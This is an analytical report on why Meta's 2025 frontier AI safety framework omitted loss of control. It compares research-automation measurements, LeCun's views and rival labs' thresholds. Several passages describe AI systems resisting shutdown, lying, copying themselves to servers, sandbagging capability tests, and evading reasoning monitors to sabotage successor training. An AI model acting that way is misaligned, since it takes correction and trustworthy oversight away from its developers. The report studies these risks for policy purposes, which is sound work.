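Meta had written in the framework that novel model capabilities might lead it to add new outcomes. Its chief executive had now described such a capability, at least in an early form, but Meta took another eight months to publish a framework that counts research automation as a route to loss of control. Slow improvement was hardly an emergency in July 2025, but that was a good time to decide what Meta would do if the improvement sped up.

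By November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that superintelligence was arriving and pointed to the recent computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). He opposed handing society over to AI by default, and he thought AI's remaining gaps were increasingly in specialist know-how, pipelines and experiments.

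Some people at Meta have gone further than the company. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that about 1,337 employees of AI developers had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development". Clark listed Meta among the companies whose senior staff had signed. Their signatures show that some individuals at Meta are concerned, but do not commit the company to anything.

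### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics doubt that automating researchers would speed up research much. Research also requires computing power, time to run experiments, and training data, and an AI system that has ideas faster does not automatically get more of these. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. Some people see AI for research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The report still recommends preparing immediately because the possible outcomes include extreme risks.

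Simple arithmetic gives the sceptics some support. Suppose researchers spend half of a project thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast unless the experiments also became quicker or fewer.

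Large gains in one part of the work can therefore produce modest gains overall. Anthropic wrote that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, in a piece listed in METR's *Notes*, uses a similar figure and standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents alone have made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. That is a big effect but far less than eightfold, and the company's overall progress could have sped up by less.

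A more technical version of the objection concerns algorithms that bring large gains only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run but by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. AI researchers with a fixed supply of computing power could not reach the larger gain, however clever they were. Davidson accepts the point but thinks the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

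### Measurements from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" meant that Claude completed most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it without human involvement.

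According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal work records, messages and documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale.

The rise in six months is too large to dismiss easily, but Anthropic used its own model to grade that model's contribution. The figure is also a share of tasks rather than of progress, so 26% would exaggerate Claude's importance if it led the routine quarter of the work while people made the decisions that everything else depended on. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to have independent evaluators check these figures from inside the company.

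There is some evidence that Claude was also improving at research decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The sceptics' argument, however, is about the speed of progress, which none of these figures measure directly. METR tried to measure it with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to *Q3.5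 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the following 12 months, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific ones.

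Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used the findings to test the objection about computing power. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in the computing power used for training. This counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It does not rule out a bottleneck later, at several times today's pace. Davidson concluded that such bottlenecks remained very plausible and that a runaway acceleration "could still go either way".

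OpenAI's figures instead measure pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to whatever comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to what actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

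Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covered 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Differences in loss this small can separate very different abilities. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's models showed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once the loss fell below 0.80, and produced a run of groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76. A fall of 0.04 would have taken about 22 months at the earlier rate, but takes about three months at the later one. People worry that research automation will shorten warning time in this way. Cybersecurity was one of the two areas that Meta's 2025 framework covered.

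The loss record does not establish that AI caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten. This explanation fits the timing well. OpenAI said that its coding agent, Codex, had contributed insights to pretraining, but that does not show how much of the improvement came from Codex.

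Anthropic's acceleration may also have an ordinary cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed that year, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Hardly anyone attributed that jump to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 was about the same size and might be the same effect arriving later.

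Neither explanation covers both companies. Reinforcement learning cannot account for OpenAI's falling loss, because pretraining loss does not depend on that stage of training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two years of stalled pretraining at OpenAI cannot explain what happened at Anthropic. A sceptic therefore needs both explanations to be true, which is quite possible, since each is plausible. But the case for AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic also rests on METR's inside view of the company, while for OpenAI it rests mostly on timing.

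The evidence for the objection about data is mixed. A general shortage of training data should have slowed OpenAI's pretraining in 2026, but pretraining sped up. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of unusual programming problems that a model must solve within five attempts and without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. If so, progress may still depend on having suitable practice material for each skill.

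Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. After Anthropic published its figures, Todd projected from them that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, now expect AI systems to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Both forecasts depend heavily on recent measurements from one company, and straight-line projections from a few months of data are unreliable.

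The case for a threshold holds even if those forecasts are wrong. Davidson finds it plausible that progress will hit a limit at several times today's pace, which would still allow the threefold speed-up in the illustration above. Even if the pace only doubled, which is METR's central estimate, a year's worth of progress at the old rate would take place between tests six months apart. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for research automation. A threshold of this kind can prompt a developer to act while the risk is still low.

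Meta had none of these measurements in February 2025, and it could reasonably have expected research automation to be years away. But according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR had already noted in August 2024 that other developers' policies used thresholds for capabilities such as automated AI research. Meta could have set a provisional threshold and stated what its research team would be allowed to do with a model that reached it.

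## What Meta's leaders have said about misalignment

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when it published its framework in February 2025, had argued for years that people had little reason to fear losing control of AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now warn about that danger. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that it was "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported.

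LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that language models are too limited to be dangerous in this way, that engineers can build safer systems around objectives and guardrails, and that AI will become safe gradually, as aircraft did. Most of these arguments concerned machines that nobody had built yet. Meta's framework governed language models, so the argument about their limits was the most relevant to it.

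### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with a drive for power because the two went together among our primate ancestors. They said natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, which AI systems, having never gone through it, will lack unless someone builds it in. LeCun's favourite example is the orangutan, which is clever but mostly solitary and has little use for rank. He told TIME in January 2024 that the smartest people do not want to dominate others. When the interviewer objected that people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power, LeCun answered that many very intelligent people, himself included, have no desire to be anyone's boss.

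This is a good argument against the film scenario of a machine that wants power for its own sake, but the main worry about misalignment does not require such a machine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, made this point to LeCun in a public discussion of the article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on.

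Russell described a robot in a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to earn as much reward as possible on average. The robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If, for example, the coffee is worth 1 point and the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off, the robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. It will therefore press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though nobody gave it a fear of death.

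LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that nobody competent would leave out a safeguard. In the example, a half-point penalty for pressing the button cuts the value of doing so to 0.5, so the robot leaves the person alone. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people, but said nobody would be stupid enough to build one.

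But a penalty only covers what the designers thought of. Zador, arguing on LeCun's side, remarked that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone because it could put a force field around its off switch. Such a robot would harm nobody, incur no penalty and still get its full point. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

Zador's better point was that attacking people is risky for the robot because they may retaliate. With the numbers above, pressing the button isn't worthwhile if the risk of losing the coffee to retaliation exceeds 1%. This argument is reassuring about weak machines, but much less so about powerful ones.

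LeCun also argued that people could change an objective whenever it caused trouble, and gave his employer, Facebook, as an example. It had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because a company with many able engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it was unremarkable because the company had seen the side effects and corrected them.

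Both readings are fair. LeCun and Russell still disagreed about whether anyone might accidentally build a very powerful system that had a bad objective and was impossible to correct. LeCun thought this unlikely. Russell's reasoning suggests that great power and resistance to correction could occur together, because a capable machine whose only goal is to get coffee has a reason to stop people from changing that goal.

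Bengio, trying to summarise the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take that risk with humanity's survival. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout agreed more often with Russell and Bengio, but thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points and found much confusion on all sides.

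In 2019, LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that without a design for one the debate amounted to "arguing about the sex of angels". Researchers have since run controlled tests on advanced systems. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio said that systems in these tests had tried to resist shutdown and lied to achieve their goals, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

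Some of these tests were very leading. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes one in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email explaining that the firm had lost interest in that goal and was shutting the chatbot down, and how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. This test is poor evidence of what a model would do in ordinary use, but it is close to Russell's example because the researchers supplied a goal and made shutdown an obstacle to it. Hinton similarly told the magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise it needs to survive.

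Language models also weaken the evolutionary argument, and LeCun has come close to saying why. After Bengio's speech in Delhi, LeCun wrote that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text (post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, 2026). Those people are products of natural selection, so a model that imitates them could pick up self-protective behaviour without anyone building in an instinct. LeCun and Zador did not consider this possibility in their article.

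### The limits of language models

LeCun told TIME that language models "can't really reason" and can plan only the kinds of things they have been trained on. In a July 2025 conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that language models did not understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason or plan well enough. If he is right, a model like Meta's Llama could hardly escape control, because escaping takes planning. This is the strongest reason in LeCun's views for leaving loss of control out of the 2025 framework.

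LeCun supported this with a rough calculation. A large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, at two bytes each, for a total of 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, for a total of roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, more than 50 times as much. TIME's interviewer objected that the text contains the history of human knowledge, while the child mostly learns basic facts about space and objects. LeCun replied that most human knowledge never appears in text.

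The calculation may explain why language models are bad at household chores, but it has little relevance to computer networks, where a model can read nearly everything it needs as text and can break into a server without understanding how objects fall.

LeCun's other technical argument was that a language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each word, however hard the question. This limits the computation behind any single word, but a model can get around much of the limit by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. LeCun has partly accepted this. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how some systems now produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. LeCun called this a very primitive form of search and said such systems are no longer pure language models.

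He had made a similar argument to Thompson, saying that something would eventually reach human-level intelligence but that people would no longer be able to call it a language model. This makes his claim harder to disprove but less useful, because a company deciding which dangers to test for needs to know what its next model will do, whatever engineers call it.

The stronger version of LeCun's claim has not held up. By 2026, a small open-weight model could break into a chain of four machines and copy itself to each, and Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research work. Both tasks involve long sequences of steps but do not require a child's physical common sense. LeCun may still be right that understanding the physical world calls for a different design, but a system that lacks this understanding can be hard to control.

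His estimates of the time remaining have also varied. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that putting all the necessary pieces together would take "at least a decade and probably much more". In July 2025 he thought machines might match or surpass people in nearly every domain within the next decade, though he expected it to take longer than that. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reported that when he was asked about superintelligence in February 2026, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. The July 2025 estimate alone would have justified some planning by a company trying to build such machines.

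### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun has long wanted to replace language models with something he considers safer. In a 2022 paper, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence, he proposed a system with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module, which scores those results. The system would search for a low-cost plan and carry it out. Its designers would fix part of the cost permanently, much as evolution fixed pain and hunger, and the system would learn to estimate the rest.

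In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) describes the aim as systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". In February 2025, the month Meta published its framework, he told an audience in Paris that AI should be controllable and safe by design. He said that language models relied instead on fine-tuning, which is further training after the main training run (quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

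The guardrails would limit the search, so the system could only choose plans that respected them. LeCun's examples in August 2025 included subservience to humans and empathy, along with simpler rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. An advantage over current practice is that LeCun's design would check every plan against a rule before acting on it, whereas people who train a language model to behave well have to hope that the training carries over to new situations.

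The hard part of LeCun's design is writing the rules. Byrnes (2023) argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design leaves a technical alignment question open. The kitchen-knife rule is fairly easy to write because a robot can measure its distance from a person, but no sensor measures empathy. The system would have to learn empathy from examples, and could learn something else that fit them, as the game-playing agent did when it learned to seek a location instead of a coin.

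LeCun said in the 2019 exchange that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective so that people could teach them to behave. That is sensible, but it means the design's safety depends on training as well as on hand-written rules.

The rules can also conflict. Two guardrails LeCun gave on the podcast were to obey humans, and not to obey them if that would hurt other humans, "within limits" that someone would have to define. A system that may disobey orders when obeying would hurt people could also conclude that it should ignore a shutdown order, if it believed that stopping would hurt someone.

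Russell thought in 2019 that nobody would manage to work out the right objective in advance and put it into a machine. He preferred systems that remain uncertain about what people want and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear. Bengio has more recently proposed an AI that makes predictions and has no goals, because goals could give it dangerous drives. LeCun rejects this because he thinks a system without an objective can't do anything useful. Bengio and LeCun agree that today's language models are unsafe but recommend nearly opposite remedies.

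LeCun told Thompson that designing objectives and guardrails that prevent dangerous behaviour was "not a solved problem", though he considered it feasible.

LeCun's plan for guardrails did not apply to Llama. On the podcast, he agreed with people who call language models uncontrollable, and his reassurance was about the systems meant to replace them. The plan was therefore no reason for Meta to leave loss of control out of a framework for language models. He was relying on those models being too limited to do much harm.

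### Safety through gradual engineering

LeCun often compares AI to jet engines. Engineers made turbojets safe by refining the design for decades, he said on the podcast, not by discovering a general principle, and eventually an aircraft with two engines could fly halfway around the world. He expects AI to develop the same way. Superintelligence is "not going to be an event", he said, because people will first build systems about as intelligent as a rat or a cat and learn to make those behave. Some will do unexpected things, and engineers will correct them. He thought it ridiculous to think that one slight mistake would kill everyone.

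In July 2025 LeCun said that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, while AI had little regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass tests and get official approval, and that chatbots had no such rules because the risk of major harm from them was small.

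The comparison with jetliners is a forecast. Anyone can calculate the risk of flying from the long record of flights and accidents, but there is no such record for machines that do not exist yet. Aviation also became safe partly by learning from failures, as LeCun acknowledged in 2019 when he mentioned that early jetliners lost their wings.

That kind of learning depends on being able to ground the other aircraft after a crash. Meta could not recall an open-weight model in the same way, so the analogy fits its usual way of releasing models particularly badly. AI systems also differ from aircraft engines in how they respond to testing. Bengio reported in 2026 that some AI systems behave differently when they know they are being tested.

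LeCun expected AI to progress gradually, and this has proved more accurate than some of the scenarios he was arguing against. No machine has taken over the world within a minute of being switched on, and developers have had many chances to find and fix faults. But gradual progress can still be too fast for careful testing, particularly if AI speeds up its own development. Bengio warned in 2019 that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

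The engine analogy supports including loss of control in a safety framework, because engineers who improve a design step by step decide what to measure at each step and which result should make them stop. LeCun drew a different conclusion on the podcast, saying that AI needed no specific safety provisions because better systems would be safer. His reasoning holds for faults that make a product worse for its buyer, such as an engine that fails in flight, but less clearly for an AI agent that finishes its work faster by ignoring a restriction, because its user may be pleased with the result.

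If engineering failed, LeCun expected good AI systems to defeat bad ones. He told TIME that "smarter, good AIs" would take down badly behaved ones, as police do with criminals. The interviewer pointed out that police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons despite the police's legal monopoly. In 2019 he had gone further, claiming that a machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would always win if it had similar computing power. Bengio took Russell's worry about such defenders to be that they would have weapons and could also be misaligned.

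Another weakness follows from LeCun's own predictions. He told Thompson that one or two open AI platforms would probably become dominant, much as Linux has among operating systems. Many of the AI police and criminals would then be versions of the same model, and a fault in that model could affect both. Using AI to police AI works better against a single rogue system than against a flaw that millions of copies share.

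### What Clegg and Zuckerberg said

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025, expressed a milder version of LeCun's view. In July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, Clegg told the BBC that many existential warnings were about models that did not exist, ones that could think for themselves and reproduce themselves. He said Meta's own models fell far short of that and were in many ways quite stupid. This was a reasonable description of Llama 2, but it did not cover what Meta would do when its models became more capable, which a safety framework is supposed to address.

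Mark Zuckerberg's disagreement with people who fear AI goes back further. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes a dinner LeCun attended, where Elon Musk would not be persuaded that he was wrong about the danger.

Zuckerberg's fullest statement on unintended harm is in his July 2024 open letter, Open Source AI Is the Path Forward. He divided harm from AI into intentional harm, where a bad actor uses a model to hurt people, and unintentional harm, where a system causes harm that the people running it did not intend. His examples of unintentional harm included bad health advice and the fear that models might replicate themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment. He argued that open models should be significantly safer in this respect because many people can examine them, and that this is why most discussion of open-source safety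 is about intentional harm.

LeCun made the same case to Thompson, adding that outsiders cannot easily assess a model's safety unless they can run and modify it. Such access does help them.

But Zuckerberg put very different problems in one category. If outsiders find that a model gives bad health advice, the developer can publish a corrected version, and most users will be better off. If they find that a model tends to copy itself and avoid deletion, publishing a corrected version won't stop the copies already running.

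The letter also makes the omission hard to explain as an oversight. Meta's chief executive had publicly mentioned self-replicating models, and given a reason to worry less about them, six months before the company published a framework with no threshold for autonomous replication.

In 2024 Zuckerberg presented openness as a protection against unintended harm, but in his July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence he suggested that new safety concerns might limit it. He did not say that misalignment was the reason, and commercial interest or concern about misuse could have led him to the same position.

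### The change of AI leadership

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang had already written about the danger that LeCun dismissed. In March 2025 he published Superintelligence Strategy with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper treats loss of control as a threat to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists, and discusses the risk of letting AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

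LeCun confirmed in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year. He had spent five years as founding director of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. Smith (2025) reported that LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, was seeking funding at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before its launch. It would work on world models, the approach he had promoted at Meta.

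His stated reasons for leaving had little to do with safety. In 2026 he said at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that Zuckerberg had created a new group to connect FAIR with the Llama organisation, and that FAIR had been drawn into its short-term goals. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, there was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. He was blunter in an interview with the Financial Times, and The Decoder used one of his remarks as the title of an article, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also admitted in the interview that Meta's published benchmark results for Llama 4 were misleading. Those results measured the model's abilities rather than its safety, but they are a reason to be cautious about any policy that depends on a company's own tests.

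Since leaving, LeCun has criticized language models more harshly but has not become more worried about losing control of AI. At VivaTech he compared people who would block the technology as dangerous to those who resisted the printing press, and saw arrogance in the belief that only a few people can control AI. He told Manyika that even if AI systems become better than scientists at solving problems, "we will still be their boss". He is describing a working relationship he hopes to see, and he assumes the systems will keep accepting instructions.

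### Whether these views caused the omission

LeCun influenced Meta's decision to release its models openly. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* reports that Zuckerberg agreed with him about releasing the first Llama model in 2023. LeCun said at VivaTech that Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly. He and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for openness until Zuckerberg took their side. Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist* credits LeCun's "spiritual leadership" for the company's commitment to open source.

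He had less formal power than his title suggests. In July 2025 he told Thompson that nobody reported to him, that he did not build products, and that he had "a bit of input" on long-term strategy. A podcast description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says he had no technical influence on Llama. All of these accounts are about making and releasing models, and influence over openness would not show that he helped choose the risks that Meta's safety policy covers.

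The 2025 framework would be a rather different document if Meta had simply written down LeCun's opinions.

| Subject | LeCun's position | The 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Told TIME that the takeover scenario was preposterous | Left it out |
| Help with biological weapons | Told TIME that current language models gave none, but that future systems were "a different story" | Set thresholds for it |
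| Specific safety provisions | Said on the podcast that AI did not need them | Set out when Meta would withhold a model or stop developing it |
| Open release | Strongly in favour | Kept it as Meta's intended approach |

The framework matches the views of Meta's chief AI scientist on loss of control and openness, but not on biological weapons or the need for special provisions. Meta planned for biological weapons even though he thought language models did not yet pose that danger, so his doubts about present models can't fully explain why the company did not also plan for loss of control.

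Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter fits the framework better than LeCun's views do. The letter separated intentional from unintentional harm and argued that openness already helped with the unintentional kind. The framework later covered only harm that people cause on purpose. Zuckerberg also had the authority to approve such a policy, which LeCun did not. This is the best evidence that the leaders' outlook contributed to the framework's omissions, but it is only a resemblance between two documents. Staff who wanted risks they could test might have drawn up the same list without considering the letter.

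The timing of the 2026 revision also fits the view that the change in leadership influenced Meta's policy. Meta added loss of control to the framework about ten months after Wang arrived and three months after LeCun left. But the company had other reasons to revise the framework, because AI agents had become much more capable in the meantime and Meta was moving away from open release. Wang might have had little to do with the change, and LeCun might have accepted it had he stayed.

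Critics therefore have good grounds for saying that the omission matched what Meta's leaders had said in public, but weaker grounds for saying that those opinions caused it. To show that they did, critics would need evidence of how the decision was made, such as an early draft with loss of control deleted or an account from someone who helped choose the six outcomes.

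## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover the same risks

When Meta published its framework in February 2025, its three main closed competitors already had thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. Their coverage of misalignment and autonomous replication was much less consistent. Only Google DeepMind set thresholds for misalignment, and it added them the day after Meta published. The three companies have since changed their rules several times, in some cases weakening earlier promises.

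### The three labs' rules in February 2025

Anthropic was then using version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. That version introduced a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The threshold covered models able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher and models able to dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect at the end of March, split these into two separate thresholds.

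Anthropic had meanwhile relaxed its rule on autonomous replication. Its 2023 policy automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy and sustain itself. Version 2.0 replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which triggered only more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and no longer thought this level of ability called for stronger safeguards.

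Anthropic's policy had no threshold for misalignment. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic listed AI systems trying to subvert their operators' goals as a future risk only a couple of months before it published research showing this behaviour in its own model. The policy dealt with misalignment mainly through its thresholds for research automation. Shortly before rewriting the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that if a model crossed the lower research threshold, the company would have to identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them.

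OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 had a category called model autonomy. OpenAI would rate a model critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, steal its own parameters despite existing security, or carry out AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI promised not to develop a model further while it remained critical after safeguards. This policy treated autonomous replication more strictly than any other from the three labs, but OpenAI replaced it in April 2025, two months after Meta published its framework.

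Google DeepMind had two thresholds for research automation, one for a model that had substantially accelerated AI progress and one for a model that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Its first framework, from May 2024, had also included a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware, but the February 2025 version dropped it.

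Meta was therefore unusual among the leading developers in having no threshold for research automation. It was less unusual on the other two risks, because two of the three closed labs had no threshold for misalignment and two had no full threshold for autonomous replication.

### Google DeepMind's section on deceptive alignment

Google DeepMind published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025. A new section covered deceptive alignment, which the company described as the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want while they are watching, but has different aims.

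Because a model's aims are hard to observe, Google DeepMind set its thresholds by ability. It would assess a model's instrumental reasoning, which means working out the intermediate steps that serve a goal, and whether it was good enough for the model to undermine people's control if it tried. The two most important abilities were situational awareness, which means working out and using relevant facts about where and how the model is running, and stealth, which means getting around basic oversight.

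At level 1, a model has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At level 2, the company cannot detect this or rule it out even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

Suppose a developer asks a model to tidy the code that trains its successor. A model below level 1 might not understand what the code is for, or might be unable to hide a harmful change from simple checks. A level 1 model could get such a change past those checks, but a monitor reading its reasoning would have a good chance of noticing the plan. A level 2 model could plan the change without writing anything suspicious in its reasoning.

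Google DeepMind proposed responding to level 1 with an automated monitor of the model's explicit reasoning. It did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient as models improved, and it left the level 2 response to further research. It called the whole approach exploratory.

These thresholds partly undercut Meta's argument that a framework should contain only risks that a company can test. Testers can give a model puzzles about its own situation, or ask it to slip a forbidden action past a monitor, without knowing how a resulting loss of control would cause a catastrophe or imagining a criminal who directs the model. Google DeepMind, like Meta, chose its thresholds by analysing foreseeable paths to severe harm, so this general method doesn't require leaving misalignment out.

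The section had serious weaknesses. It said little about what the company would do at the most dangerous level and did not promise to stop development there. It also depended on capability tests, which a deceptive model might fail on purpose. Still, it shows that a large developer could write at least provisional thresholds with the knowledge available that week.

Google DeepMind kept misalignment in version 3.0 of its safety framework, from September 2025. According to METR's survey of safety frameworks, this version divides thresholds into three sets, covering misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities, closing a gap that Meta's 2025 framework also had.

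### Anthropic's wider coverage and weaker promises

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. On 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic now has a separate threshold for misalignment. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. They must also be capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, because these systems could interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety.

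Anthropic promises to report on the abilities and propensities of such systems, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It recommends that every developer also make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out this kind of sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic's models cross the research threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

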